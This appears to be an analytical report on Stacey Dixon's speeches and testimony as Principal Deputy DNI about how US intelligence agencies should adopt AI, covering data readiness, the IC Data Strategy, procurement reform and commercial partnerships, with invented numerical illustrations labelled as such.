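# Stacey Dixon on the adoption of AI by US intelligence agencies, 2021–2025

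## Dixon's post and the record of their remarks

Stacey Dixon is an American intelligence official, originally trained in mechanical engineering, who held the second-ranking post over the US intelligence agencies, that of Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence (Principal Deputy DNI), from August 2021 to January 2025. In speeches and interviews as Principal Deputy DNI, Dixon argued that the agencies should make more use of artificial intelligence (AI), and that this would require usable data, easier buying from companies, trained staff and public trust. The post has rather limited powers of command despite its high rank, which affects how much these statements counted for. What can now be said about them also depends on who recorded them.

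### The intelligence community and ODNI

Eighteen US government organisations collect and analyse intelligence, and officials call the group the intelligence community (IC). A few, like the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), are independent, but most belong to a larger department. The Department of Defense includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates spy satellites; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images.

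Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2004 to coordinate all of them, after the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks found serious intelligence failures. *ODNI, IC partners explore “GEOINT”* (Moody, 2022) summarises a speech in which Dixon said ODNI's purpose was to encourage collaboration and reduce the hoarding of information. ODNI is itself one of the 18. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads it and advises the president. Avril Haines was DNI for nearly all of Dixon's term.

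The agencies divide their work largely by kind of source. Imagery, intercepted signals and human informants each have their own branch, called an intelligence discipline or "INT". Geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, draws on imagery and other information about places, and its industry meets every year at the GEOINT Symposium. The boundaries between disciplines change. In her 2024 speech at the symposium, published by ODNI as *PDDNI Dixon As-Delivered Remarks at GEOINT 2024 Symposium* (2024), Dixon noted that a 2021 statute had redefined GEOINT to reach "from seabed to space". The community had also just agreed on a definition of open-source intelligence that includes commercially available information, which is data that anyone, including a government, can buy from companies. Some of this data is about private individuals.

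### What a Principal Deputy can and cannot do

Dixon described the job before taking it, in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Dr. Stacey Dixon* (2021). By law, the Principal Deputy assists the Director and exercises the Director's powers when the Director is absent or unable to act. In practice, the two manage ODNI day to day. Haines wanted Dixon to concentrate on integrating the community's budget, policies, capabilities, collection and technology. These areas could easily include AI, though Dixon did not mention it there.

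Dixon's direct reports would all be ODNI officials, namely its deputy directors and the heads of its centres, offices and oversight functions. Dixon worked with the other agencies through their seconds-in-command, as their main point of contact and as chair of the Deputies Committee, which discusses and decides how to allocate resources across the community. Dixon told the 2024 symposium that ODNI's leaders had set up a Commercial Strategy Board in 2023, with Dixon as its head, to review what the agencies need from companies and publish unclassified documents describing those needs. These roles fit the description of the Principal Deputy as "a problem solver and bridge-builder" in Dixon's *Statement for the Record* (2021), the opening statement for the confirmation hearing.

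The budget is probably ODNI's strongest means of influencing the agencies. The DNI develops the annual budget of the National Intelligence Program and must ensure that the agencies carry it out. The law also allows some funds to be moved during the year, with notice to Congress above set thresholds. But the Secretary of Defense is in charge of a separate budget, the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that serves the armed forces. Dixon told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the two sides could coordinate these programmes better. Dixon also expected no extra money in the short term. If that was right, a new AI project would usually have to replace something else in the budget.

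ODNI has less control over standards. It sets rules for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and evaluates the agencies' work every year. The 2020 evaluation found that their analysis did well on relevance but badly on conveying uncertainty, which suggests the limits of ODNI's control, since it can grade the work but cannot redo it. Dixon promised to continue a shift in computer systems from common services for all agencies to a "federated" model, in which agencies tailor systems to their own missions as long as the systems still work together. Interoperability, the ability of different agencies' systems to exchange and use data, recurs throughout Dixon's later speeches.

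A clause of the National Security Act of 1947, which the senators quoted in one of their questions, shows most clearly how indirect the DNI's authority is. The DNI must ensure that the CIA complies with the Constitution and the law, and must do the same for the other agencies "through the host executive departments that manage the programs and activities". Discipline works similarly. Each agency investigates its own staff, and if its head fails to act, the Principal Deputy can take the matter to the DNI and recommend a review.

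Critics of the 2004 law thought Congress had made the DNI too weak from the start, mainly because it left the NSA, the NRO and the NGA under the Department of Defense. In answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Dixon reported no problems in the oversight of the defence agencies and asked for no new powers, on the ground of not yet knowing enough to judge. A nominee awaiting a vote has good reason to answer like that, so this is weak evidence that the powers were adequate. Dixon also pointed out that most comparable oversight offices sit within one department and have direct lines of management, whereas ODNI has to work across 18 organisations with distinct management structures.

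On AI, a Principal Deputy could press for common data standards, argue for a project in the budget and bring the agencies' deputies together. Nothing in Dixon's account of the job suggests that its holder could tell the NSA which software to use.

### Career before and after the appointment

Dixon trained as an engineer, though not in computing. *Dr. Stacey A. Dixon* (2023), a profile by USGIF, the foundation that runs the GEOINT Symposium, lists a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Stanford in 1993, then a master's and a doctorate from Georgia Tech, specializing in biomechanics. The doctoral thesis was about coronary arteries. Dixon then spent two years as a research fellow in tissue engineering at the University of Minnesota. Dixon moved into intelligence partly because the fellowship ended during a downturn. "What I needed most at the time was a job", Dixon told the senators.

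From 2003 to 2007, Dixon worked for the CIA on assignment to the NRO's technology directorate. Dixon then spent three years on the staff of the House of Representatives' intelligence committee, ending as its budget director, and joined the NGA in November 2010, holding posts there that included deputy director of research.

Two later jobs bear more closely on AI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is ODNI's research agency, which funds outside scientists and companies to work on hard technical problems. Dixon became its deputy director in January 2016 and its director in September 2018, according to USGIF, and left in mid-2019 to become deputy director of the NGA. The NGA relies on satellite imagery, so it has an obvious use for software that can look through pictures faster than people can. Dixon told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agency was investing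 in automation to speed up its processes. Dixon therefore came to ODNI having managed research, dealt with technology as a customer, and learned at first hand how the budget works. That experience is useful for getting AI into agencies, but it is different from being an authority on the technology, and Dixon's remarks are best read with that in mind.

The Senate confirmed Dixon by voice vote on 3 August 2021, and ODNI's official biography, *Dr. Stacey Dixon*, dates the start of the term to the following day. When Haines left office on 20 January 2025, Dixon became acting DNI under the incoming Trump administration and served for five days, until Lora Shiao took over. ODNI now lists Aaron Lukas, a former CIA station chief, as Principal Deputy. Dixon has since become a professor of the practice at Georgia Tech, teaching national intelligence.

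### The appearances and their sources

The speeches most relevant to this report took place at a few industry and government conferences. DoDIIS, in the table below, is the yearly conference on defence intelligence information systems that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) hosts. INSA is the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, which brings together officials and contractors. The Potomac Officers Club organises events for a similar audience.

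| Date | Venue | Type of source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2021 | GEOINT Symposium, St. Louis | ODNI article and trade press, with quotations | Partnership with industry; testing and security of commercial products |
| 6 December 2021 | DoDIIS, Phoenix | DIA article, one sentence on Dixon | Threats from strategic competitors |
| 26 April 2022 | GEOINT Symposium, Colorado | ODNI article and trade press, with quotations | Combining intelligence disciplines; sharing information |
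| 13 December 2022 | DoDIIS, San Antonio | Two official articles; official video | Interoperable data; collaboration |
| 3 August 2023 | INSA discussion | One press report, mostly paraphrase | Adopting AI; readiness of data and staff |
| September 2023 | Potomac Officers Club Intel Summit, McLean, Virginia | One press report, with quotations | Data, AI and public trust |
| 6 May 2024 | GEOINT Symposium, Kissimmee, Florida | Official transcript | Space, trust, partnerships and integration |

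Dixon also spoke about partnerships in space at the Space Symposium in Colorado Springs in April 2022, according to ODNI's *News Articles 2022* (2022). *A Conversation with Dr. Stacey Dixon, PDDNI*, a podcast interview for the Washington think tank CSIS, covered innovation and the intelligence community's future, but its published description does not mention AI.

INSA also holds a much larger yearly event, the Intelligence and National Security Summit, with AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Haines addressed the opening session in 2021, according to AFCEA's *Five Thrusts Define U.S. Intelligence Strategy*, and again in 2024. INSA's *2024 Intelligence and National Security Summit* (2024) does not list Dixon among the speakers. The INSA remarks on AI come from the separate discussion in August 2023.

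The 2024 transcript is the best source in the table, but Dixon mentioned AI in only one sentence of it, about the need to integrate data before applying AI. The remarks were mainly about keeping space safe and working with companies. ODNI's *Speeches & Interviews 2024* (2024) contains no other text that is identifiably Dixon's; most of the entries are speeches by Haines. The only comparable material in Dixon's own words is the set of answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Dixon mentioned AI twice there, both times as a way of handling large amounts of data and alongside machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from examples.

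The sources for the October 2021 speech are better than they first look. Moody (2021), of ODNI's communications office, wrote the official account. SpaceNews (2021) ran the fullest independent one, and Trajectory Magazine's *The Power of Partnership* (2021) appeared in the symposium's own daily edition. Moody and SpaceNews both quote a passage about a new chapter in relations with industry, and their versions differ by only a few small words. ODNI also seems to have posted a text. Its *Speeches & Interviews 2021* (2021) includes the opening of a GEOINT address without naming the speaker, but a line about the community's progress during the pandemic matches one that Trajectory Magazine attributes to Dixon.

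Paraphrases of Dixon's remarks are less reliable than direct quotations, even in official accounts. According to Moody, Dixon said that NASA ended the space shuttle programme in 2005. The shuttle last flew in 2011, so either Dixon misspoke or the summary is wrong, though the error is trivial.

In an April 2022 speech, Dixon described a pilot project called Unity, which was to use machine learning to help combine information from different intelligence disciplines. Trajectory Magazine's *Integrating the INTs* reports the remark, with quotations. Moody's official account of the same speech for ODNI mentions neither Unity nor machine learning, so the trade magazine is the only source for the remark.

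The Defense Intelligence Agency's written accounts of the 2021 and 2022 DoDIIS conferences report nothing from Dixon about AI. *DIA at DoDIIS* (2021) gives Dixon one sentence. *DoDIIS Worldwide Day 1* (2022) has a good deal about AI, all of it from other speakers, including the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and quotes Dixon on interoperable data and "radical collaboration". Borovina's *DoDIIS 2022 Shines Light on Need for Collaboration* (2022), which ODNI published, has the same emphasis. Dixon's exact words from 2022 are in the Defense Intelligence Agency's video *2022 DoDIIS Conference* (2022), a recording of about an hour and a half that Dixon shares with two other speakers.

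Dixon said most about AI in two talks in 2023, which are also the most thinly sourced. GovCon Wire's *Strategic Competition & Data Take Center Stage* is the account of the Intel Summit speech. It quotes Dixon at some length, including on the IC Data Strategy, ODNI's 2023–2025 plan for making data easier to find, share and use with AI. The article is also partly promotional. It introduces Dixon as a "four-time Wash100 Award winner" and ends by urging readers to register for the organiser's next summit, so the reporter is unlikely to have pressed Dixon on how much progress the agencies had actually made.

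Broadband Breakfast reported the INSA discussion in *Office of National Intelligence Adopting AI for Data Processing* (2023), a short article that misspells Dixon's first name and quotes one full sentence directly. The rest is paraphrase, including the point that the first steps are to build a workforce that understands AI and to get data ready for it, which means cleaning, labelling and formatting the data so that software can find and process it. The article also reports Dixon as saying that "the agency" already used AI for some automation, though not widely enough. "The agency" here means ODNI, an office that mostly coordinates others. Dixon may well have meant the whole intelligence community, which would be a much bigger claim, but the article gives no way to tell.

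## Why Dixon wanted more AI, and why data came first

Dixon never set out the whole case for AI in one place. The remarks do fit together, though, into an argument with four premises:

1. The agencies collect more data than their staff can read (interview, March 2024).
2. AI can sort through it (GEOINT, April 2022), and rival states and non-state groups are gaining the same technology (INSA, August 2023).
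3. AI needs data that has labels, comes in a suitable format and can move between agencies (interview, March 2024; GEOINT, May 2024).
4. Much of the agencies' data falls short of that (interview, March 2024).

Dixon's conclusion, clearest in the INSA remarks, is that the agencies should repair their data while using AI more widely. Most of her argument is hard to dispute in outline. The claim about labels is the most open to challenge, because language models can now interpret text that nobody has cleaned up.

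### Too much data, and rivals with the same tools

The March 2024 interview was an episode of the web series *Scrambled*. GovExec's event page, *Episode 1* (2024), dates it to 5 March and describes a conversation about Afghanistan and Ukraine. The remarks on AI come from Perez, a technology reporter for MeriTalk, who wrote that Dixon said an overwhelming amount of data made it hard to draw useful conclusions.

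Other officials agreed. Lori Wade, the intelligence community's chief data officer, said that people could no longer get through the volume of data on their own, according to Federal News Network's *Intel community’s new data strategy looks to lay foundations of AI future*. ODNI's *Vision for the IC Information Environment* (2024), a technology roadmap that Haines signed, describes data growing "from terabytes to zettabytes". A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the phrase is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

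An agency can have too much data and still lack the data it needs. Dixon told the Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2021 that demand for collection still exceeded supply. Faster sorting helps with a backlog, but it cannot provide an image of a site that no satellite passed over.

At INSA on 3 August 2023, Dixon gave another reason to adopt AI quickly. According to Broadband Breakfast, AI had spread so widely that adversaries could more easily obtain harmful technologies. Dixon thought that terrorists and other non-state groups should not have AI but that the threat existed anyway, and that ODNI was adopting AI to stay ahead of them. The article names no group or incident. The reasoning, as reported, is also incomplete, because a terrorist group's use of AI to plan an attack is not in itself a reason for the NGA to sort satellite pictures by machine. The NGA would want to do that even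 if no rival had AI. Rivals mainly make adoption more urgent, because a state that processes its intelligence faster can act sooner.

Officials have since continued to make the same point. Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025) quotes Lakshmi Raman, who directed the CIA's AI office, calling AI "a strategic necessity" and reports her warning that adversaries were moving quickly. In GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, leaders of the DIA, the NGA and the NRO also gave competition with foreign militaries as their reason for using AI. All of these officials were explaining why their own programmes mattered, so their agreement is fairly weak evidence.

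Dixon's most specific warning, at GEOINT in May 2024, was that convincing fake imagery already existed and that some people intended to use it to undermine trust. Dixon did not mention AI at that point in the speech, but image generators are an obvious source of such imagery. An agency with poor records of where its pictures came from would have trouble spotting fakes.

### Dixon's remarks on data

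Before becoming Principal Deputy DNI, Dixon was deputy director of the NGA. In that role, Dixon told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the agency was working out how to get its data into the formats needed to build good algorithms. The near-term goal was to automate routine work and leave people more time for critical thinking.

As Principal Deputy DNI, Dixon put more emphasis on joining up data from different agencies. In remarks reported by SpaceNews, Dixon argued that algorithms are more effective when they run over several agencies' datasets together than when they run separately and have their results combined later. An invented example shows why this can be true. Suppose one suspicious ship in ten is smuggling weapons. One agency has a satellite image showing something three times as likely for a smuggler as for an innocent ship, and another has an intercepted signal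 that is equally telling. Either clue alone raises the probability of smuggling from 10% to 25%. Together they raise it to 50%, provided that the clues arise independently among smugglers and among innocent ships. If each agency's software discards anything below 40%, both discard the ship, and it is missing from the results they later combine.

Dixon's first priority in a speech at GEOINT on 26 April 2022 was "integrating the INTs", which meant connecting the intelligence disciplines, and the Unity pilot project was an attempt to do so. Better connections would shorten the time between detecting something and acting on it, partly by letting a detection from one sensor prompt another to look at the same place. According to Trajectory Magazine, Unity would link the agencies' existing platforms and workflows, and its machine-learning models would help staff "sift through enormous quantities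 of noise". Dixon described what the pilot would do but gave no results. The May 2024 speech returned to the same subject without mentioning Unity, so the project is better evidence of what Dixon wanted than of what the agencies achieved.

Dixon's call for "radical collaboration" at DoDIIS on 13 December 2022 was also about data. The Defense Intelligence Agency said the aim was to make the best use of everything the agencies collect or acquire "throughout its lifecycle", from obtaining data to disposing of it. Another speaker, Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, linked data to AI. He said that the Defense Department had to help its staff build labelled data, which they could then give to companies to make working models. Douglas Cossa, the DIA's chief information officer, pointed to a more basic need, the networks that carry the data.

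By August 2023 Dixon was saying that AI was already in use, but not widely enough. At INSA, Dixon also said it was important to see "the agency" as a data organisation and not just an intelligence one. The article does not explain the distinction, but Dixon probably meant that an agency should stop treating data as raw material for one report and keep it in good order for uses nobody has thought of yet.

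In the *Scrambled* interview, Dixon said data needs to be "conditioned" and "tagged" in a format that makes it useful for AI. Conditioning means cleaning data and making it consistent. Tagging an image might mean recording its time, place, sensor, owner and classification in fields that software can search. Perez reported that Dixon also said the community was "retroactively making data more useful" for current tools. Old data will probably cost more to prepare than new data, because the people who knew how a file came about may have left.

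Dixon made the strongest version of the claim at GEOINT on 6 May 2024, saying that collection systems had to work together "end-to-end" and that the agencies could apply AI and machine learning to their vast stores of data only when they could integrate them. Taken literally, this is wrong. Software can search one agency's images for aircraft without another agency's help, and Dixon had said nine months earlier that AI was already in use. The next sentence of the speech, which says that integration is needed to get the "full potential" of combining data, is easier to defend. It is close to what Dixon had argued to SpaceNews, and it allows for AI being useful on data that has not been integrated.

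### The IC Data Strategy

ODNI's *IC Data Strategy 2023–2025*, published in July 2023, set out actions for all 18 organisations. Haines wrote the introduction, and Wade and the agencies' chief data officers were to carry it out. Dixon's public role was to promote it. In the September 2023 keynote that GovCon Wire reported, Dixon promised "a seamless environment for our data sharing" and linked this to preparing data for AI.

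The strategy has four focus areas:

- **Data management from start to finish.** Agencies plan how they will handle data from collection to disposal.
- **Interoperability and analytics.** Agencies adopt common data services and make their data AI-ready.
- **Partnerships.** Agencies work with companies and universities on new ways of handling data.
- **Workforce.** All staff learn to find, understand and share data.

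ODNI admitted in its strategy that the intelligence community had "not significantly prioritized data as a strategic and operational" asset and was not fielding AI at the pace and scale it needed. HSToday, a homeland security news site, quotes the strategy at length, including its proposal to shift from a "system-centric" to a "data-centric" arrangement. In a system-centric arrangement, data belongs to the program that stores it, and other programs may be unable to read it. A data-centric arrangement uses common standards so that many programs can read the same data.

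The main tool for new data is a management plan. Each time an agency collects or buys a dataset, it must set out how it will move, store, use, share and dispose of the data, according to GovExec's *Get serious about data, US intelligence leaders tell agencies* (2023). Wade said a new directive on data management would apply this requirement to open-source, commercial and classified data. This is the right time to plan, since it is usually easier to record where a file came from when it arrives than ten years later.

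ODNI was also developing a shared catalogue. Wade told Federal News Network that each agency could keep its own catalogue but had to be able to connect it to the shared one. Wade expected cataloguing to improve the data, because staff have to tag and label a dataset to list it. Analysts can also use a catalogue to find out that a dataset exists, even if they don't have access to it.

ODNI had already set these goals in its *Intelligence Community Information Environment (IC IE) Data Strategy 2017-2021*, which called for protecting and sharing data properly and building shared data services. ODNI's 2023 admission therefore suggests the earlier plan had not worked very well.

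Official accounts of progress also differ. According to Moody's account for ODNI, Dixon said in an April 2022 speech that barriers to sharing information within the community "have fallen". Trajectory Magazine reported that in the same speech Dixon insisted there was a long way to go. ODNI wrote in the May 2024 roadmap that too much of the community's data was still "stove-piped", or stuck inside separate organisations, and that the community did not systematically tag, catalogue and condition it.

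The roadmap gives no figure for how much data has this problem. ODNI also had a motive to stress the problem, because it was asking for "strategic and substantial investment". Still, officials rarely volunteer that their own records are in poor shape, and ODNI did so twice in a year. The claim that much of the data was not ready for AI therefore seems well supported for 2023 and 2024.

### How missing labels add up

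A modest shortage of labels can do a lot of damage once software has to combine sources. The following figures are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 events, each with one satellite image and one written report, and software can match the two only if both have usable labels for time and place. If 60% of the images and 50% of the reports have such labels, and labelling is independent, the share of pairs that software can match is

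0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

or 300 pairs out of 1,000. Each collection is at least half labelled, yet 70% of the matches are out of reach. Adding an intercepted signal for each event, also with labels half the time, would cut the complete sets to 150.

The number of matches depends on the independence assumption. If staff label the important events carefully in both collections, the labelled items will tend to coincide, and the number could rise to 500. If the labelled images and reports overlap as little as possible, it falls to 100. In this example, labelling another 100 reports, spread evenly over the events, would add 60 matches, while labelling another 100 images would add only 50, so it is better to fix the worse-kept collection first.

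Access restrictions can reduce the total further. If the rules let an analyst's software open both items in only half of the 300 matchable pairs, 150 pairs remain, and better labels alone would not recover the other 150.

### What language models change

In much of machine learning, a "label" is the right answer attached to a training example, such as the word "tank" on a photograph of a tank. Martell was talking about this kind of label, which is used to build models. A label can also be a record of when, where and how an agency obtained a file and who may see it. Dixon's word "tagged" could cover both meanings, although the emphasis on sharing and integration makes the second more likely.

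Language models weaken the case for doing all this labelling by hand. A model can read an untagged report, pick out the dates and place names, and write the tags. If this raised the share of labelled reports in the invented example from 50% to 95%, matches would rise from 300 to 570 with no change to the images. Some of the tags would be wrong, so staff would have to check a sample.

As early as 2021, Dixon's answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee called for using AI and machine learning to improve "data discovery, tagging, and processing", which made AI one of the tools for repairing the data. ODNI's strategy also relied on automation to prepare and label data, and aimed to cut the time needed to take in a new dataset from weeks to minutes. The agencies therefore did not need to finish fixing their data before starting on AI. Dixon's advice to do both together fits this evidence better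 than the May 2024 statement about integration.

But a model cannot reliably learn some facts about a file by reading it. One is who may see the file, which depends on rules and on agreements with whoever supplied it. Another is its classification. ODNI noted in the roadmap that data often takes on the classification of the system that holds it, so a harmless file on a highly classified network can be as hard to share as the sensitive files around it. A report's text may also not identify its source. Two reports that seem to confirm each other may come from the same informant, and a summary that counted them separately would overstate the evidence.

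Recording where a report came from carries a risk, because the details that help an analyst judge it could also expose the person who supplied it. At GEOINT 2022, Dixon called the balance between protecting "sources and methods" and sharing information "tough" but necessary. Dixon had also acknowledged to the senators that people naturally want to control their own sources of information, especially when lives are at stake. This is a more sympathetic explanation for hoarding than bureaucratic habit, and it means better software will not remove all of the resistance to sharing.

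Agencies can sometimes share intelligence more widely by using commercial sources. Dixon's example was the release of intelligence about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which, according to Trajectory Magazine, commercial industry had made possible. A commercial satellite picture can show troops without revealing what a secret satellite can see. For restricted data, ODNI proposed in the roadmap that staff with the right clearances should be able to search several protected collections at once, which then took a lot of time and labour. An AI system that answers questions from those collections would need the same access limits, or its answers could disclose files that the user had no right to open.

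### Whether data still holds AI back

More recent sources still treat data as a problem but put more weight on rules and checking. According to the description of INSA's podcast *From Action Plan to Mission Impact*, the data scientist Ian McCulloh discussed why data quality and integrity are essential to adopting AI. The University of Virginia's *U.S. Intelligence Community Data Policy and AI Risk Matrix* (2026) accompanies a report that examined the IC Data Strategy and found unresolved governance problems throughout the life of intelligence data. These problems concern privacy, data integrity and the responsible use of AI, and common formats would not settle them.

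A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief disagrees more directly with the idea that data comes first. It names tradecraft, the methods intelligence officers use to gather, check and judge information, as a primary constraint, ahead of technology. An analyst may now get machine-generated connections in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources, and faster analysis can make that queue longer.

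The same article reports that AI has advanced most in geospatial, signals and open-source intelligence, which all have plenty of data. The NSA uses it to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, and the CIA's OSIRIS system summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions about it. Open-source intelligence has arguably made the most progress, even though social media posts are very untidy, which is evidence against the view that AI needs tidy data. But open-source material is unclassified, so far fewer people have to give permission before software can read it. If that explains the difference, it supports Dixon's point about sharing more than the point about format.

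ODNI's timetable suggests that the work on sharing is unfinished. The roadmap set targets for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, for guidance on data management plans, a common design for data systems, and ways to search protected collections. The tools and services to implement the common design were not due until fiscal year 2027. ODNI stated that the roadmap did not oblige any agency to act. Even if every agency is on schedule, in December 2026 they are still building the kind of integration that Dixon described in May 2024 as a condition for using AI.

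## Commercial partnerships, procurement and staff

Agencies need software to use even well-kept data, and companies make much of that software. Dixon wanted the agencies to buy more from these companies. In her 2021, 2022 and 2024 speeches, she explained in some detail what she expected of suppliers and why buying was so slow. She said much less about the staff who would build, test and run the software.

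### Supporter, but not main funder

Dixon's GEOINT speech of 6 October 2021 was mostly about commercial satellite imagery and its analysis. Its model was NASA, which had started buying rocket launches from companies. According to Trajectory Magazine, Dixon asked whether the same approach could work for "imaging services and analytics", and suggested that it could if the agencies became easier to work with. Part of the reason was that foreign companies were catching up, some of them in countries where the line between civilian and military business is blurred. Edwards (2021), in *Stacey Dixon*, quotes a warning from the same speech that if the United States failed to adapt, "others will set the rules".

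According to Moody, Dixon told the audience that the government wanted to be "a better customer", but she did not promise that it would buy more. SpaceNews (2021) reported that the government would remain the industry's "biggest supporter, though not necessarily your biggest funder". This support largely meant lighter regulation. Dixon called the licensing of commercial imaging satellites slow and opaque, and said that government departments had halved the time they took to review new licences in less than three years. SpaceNews links the faster reviews to the IC Commercial Space Council, but ODNI had set up the council only a year earlier, so it was probably not the only cause. Dixon also wanted to remove limits on American companies where foreign rivals already sold the same thing.

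This offer suits some AI companies better than others. A company that sells language models to millions of customers can develop them without the government's money, but one whose software interprets foreign radar signals may have no other buyers, so support without funding would not help it much.

### Testing and supplier security

According to SpaceNews, Dixon said in 2021 that the algorithms being bought were only as good as "rigorous independent testing and evaluation" had shown them to be.

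A supplier's own test may not be enough. Suppose a program spots 90% of missile launchers in satellite images and raises a false alarm on 5% of images without one. If the company tests it on a set in which half the images show a launcher, about 95% of its alerts will be correct. If an agency then runs the program on 10,000 images, of which only ten show a launcher, it will find nine of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be correct. Even if the company reports its results accurately, only a test with a realistic share of launcher images would warn the agency of this.

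At GEOINT 2024, Dixon suggested testing forecasting tools by having them predict something and then seeing whether it happens (SpaceNews, 2024). This prevents a developer from fitting the tool to events that are already known. The test is slow for rare events, though, and a tool that forecasts coups might need years to build up a meaningful score. No published account of either speech specifies who should do the testing or what score a product would need.

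The other condition was security. In 2021 Dixon asked companies to invest in cybersecurity, network protection and ways to detect disloyal staff. By 2024 the demands also covered the companies' own suppliers. *PDDNI Dixon Remarks at NCSC's Annual Supply Chain Technical Exchange Conference* (2024) is the prepared text of a speech on 24 April to a conference run by ODNI's counterintelligence centre. Dixon listed AI among the technologies whose supply chains the agencies were trying to protect, and said that China sought to overtake the United States in the same fields, by espionage and theft if necessary. ODNI had written new guidance for assessing these risks. Responsibility was to start with the main contractor and pass down to its subcontractors "to the nth degree".

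For an AI product, that chain could include the suppliers of the training data, the underlying model and the computers that run it. Two weeks later at GEOINT, Dixon invited companies to help write the rules and offered to warn them of threats to their systems in return. She also asked them to find out who was buying their products, so that adversaries could not get them through intermediaries.

These demands conflict with the aim of making procurement easier. A start-up with 20 employees may give up on a sale because, unlike a large contractor, it can't afford a department to investigate subcontractors. Dixon acknowledged in April 2024 that companies also had to consider cost and schedule, and asked for ideas on the right balance.

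### The May 2022 remedies

Dixon discussed the government's own failings in a May 2022 keynote at a summit on how the intelligence agencies buy technology. GovCon Wire's *Stacey Dixon*, the organiser's report of the event, quotes Dixon calling the procurement process "static" and "notorious for its inefficiency". Dixon wanted to begin with specific obstacles instead of a grand vision, and offered a remedy for each.

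To speed up contracting, ODNI and the CIA were using robotic process automation, which is software that carries out repetitive clerical steps by following set rules. They used it for two tasks. One was contract close-out, the paperwork that follows a finished job, such as settling the last bills and releasing unspent money. The other was the "responsibility determination", a check before the award that a company has the finances and the record to do the work. Of the two, only the responsibility determination can directly delay an agency in getting a new tool. Faster close-out helps indirectly, by giving contracting staff more time for other work. The article has no figure for the time saved.

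Another obstacle was that agencies did not share what they knew about buying. ODNI was building a central collection of terms that agencies had already negotiated, including data rights, which determine who may use and share what an agency has bought. A contracting officer could then start from the terms another agency had agreed with the same company. ODNI was also developing shared training and a clearing house for tools and advice.

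The problem continued after the speech, and in a 2025 solicitation reposted by BidNet Direct (2025), the government admitted that the community had a "commercial data acquisition duplication problem". ODNI was looking for a company to run a consortium that would buy commercial data once and let all the agencies use it in one place. According to Biometric Update, bidders had to show they could identify AI-generated datasets and handle privacy assessments.

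The last obstacle was a lack of suitable facilities. Work on the most sensitive intelligence must be done in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room or building with strict controls on who and what may enter. A company without access to one cannot read a highly classified description of what an agency needs, let alone discuss it. Dixon said there was now a dedicated unclassified space where companies, academics and officials could meet, and that ODNI was working to open more SCIF locations to companies that had little or no access. Wider SCIF access would help small companies most, though their staff would still need security clearances.

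### The Commercial Strategy Board

Companies can also save time if they know what the agencies want before a contract appears. ODNI was already working to tell them before the Commercial Strategy Board existed. In October 2021 its science and technology director, John Beieler, said that ODNI's priorities were in highly classified documents and that it was preparing unclassified versions, according to SpaceNews. One of these was the *FY2022–2026 ODNI S&T Investment Landscape*; Haines and Dixon signed its foreword. ODNI described it as a way to communicate the agencies' problems to "prospective solvers", and deliberately did not prescribe technologies to solve them.

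The 2023 board, which Dixon chaired, was meant to do something similar for commercial data and analytics. Dixon said at GEOINT 2024 that the board "publishes unclassified documents", which were meant to help companies make better business decisions. Breaking Defense's *Space Force gets vote on IC Commercial Space Council* (2024) calls it the Commercial Space Strategy Board. If that name is right, the board dealt with satellite data and its analysis, so a company selling a language model would have had little reason to consult it.

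No document with the board's name on it seems to have become public. The board may have sent its documents directly to companies or issued them under another office's name, and unclassified documents are not always released to the public. Dixon's statement is therefore the main evidence that the board published anything.

In August 2023, ODNI invited sellers of satellite data and analysis to describe the barriers they met, SpaceNews reported. ODNI acknowledged in the request that spending on commercial analysis, which includes the use of AI to interpret images, was still small compared with spending on the data itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, replied that contract delays drove innovation abroad, as had happened with radar-imaging satellites. Its members stood to gain from faster contracts, but Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had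 reached a similar view.

GAO's *National Security Space* (2022) found that the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon were slow to take up new commercial satellite capabilities and had no measures of their progress. GAO recommended that ODNI ensure the agencies set such measures and decide who was responsible for buying commercial analysis. In April 2026, more than three and a half years later, ODNI told GAO that the draft measures were still under review and that it was still working on a document about responsibilities. As far as is known, Dixon's board was not responsible for these documents, but they deal with much the same subjects as its work.

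### Stone's objection

Corin Stone's 2021 analysis in Just Security, *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*, suggests that Dixon's remedies did not address the biggest causes of delay. Stone blames budget and contracting rules, which require agencies to know what they want years in advance.

A new programme must have its requirements settled before it enters a three-year budget cycle. The money comes in separate categories, such as research, procurement and maintenance, and agencies cannot easily move it between them. Most of it expires at the end of the fiscal year. The contract is usually based on a detailed statement of work, and the agency judges the company by how strictly it follows that statement.

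Stone thinks these rules are reasonable for satellites and aircraft, whose requirements should stay fairly stable, but they suit AI badly. A detailed specification will be out of date by the time the product arrives, and developers alternate between research and maintenance as they update a model. An agency also cannot predict when a breakthrough will make a purchase worthwhile, so it may lose its money while waiting.

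Automating paperwork does not change any of this. If, for illustration, a new AI project waits 36 months for its place in the budget and then 24 months for a contract, software that removes three months of paperwork shortens the 60-month wait by 5%. An agency that already has suitable money can skip the first 36 months, but the spending categories and the expiry date still restrict what it can do.

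Some of Dixon's other remedies are more convincing. Shared terms and training address two more of Stone's complaints, that each agency used its buying powers separately and that too few officers understood the flexible options they already had. Stone wanted much more, including incentive pay for contracting experts and an end to judging them mainly by how much money they commit before the year ends.

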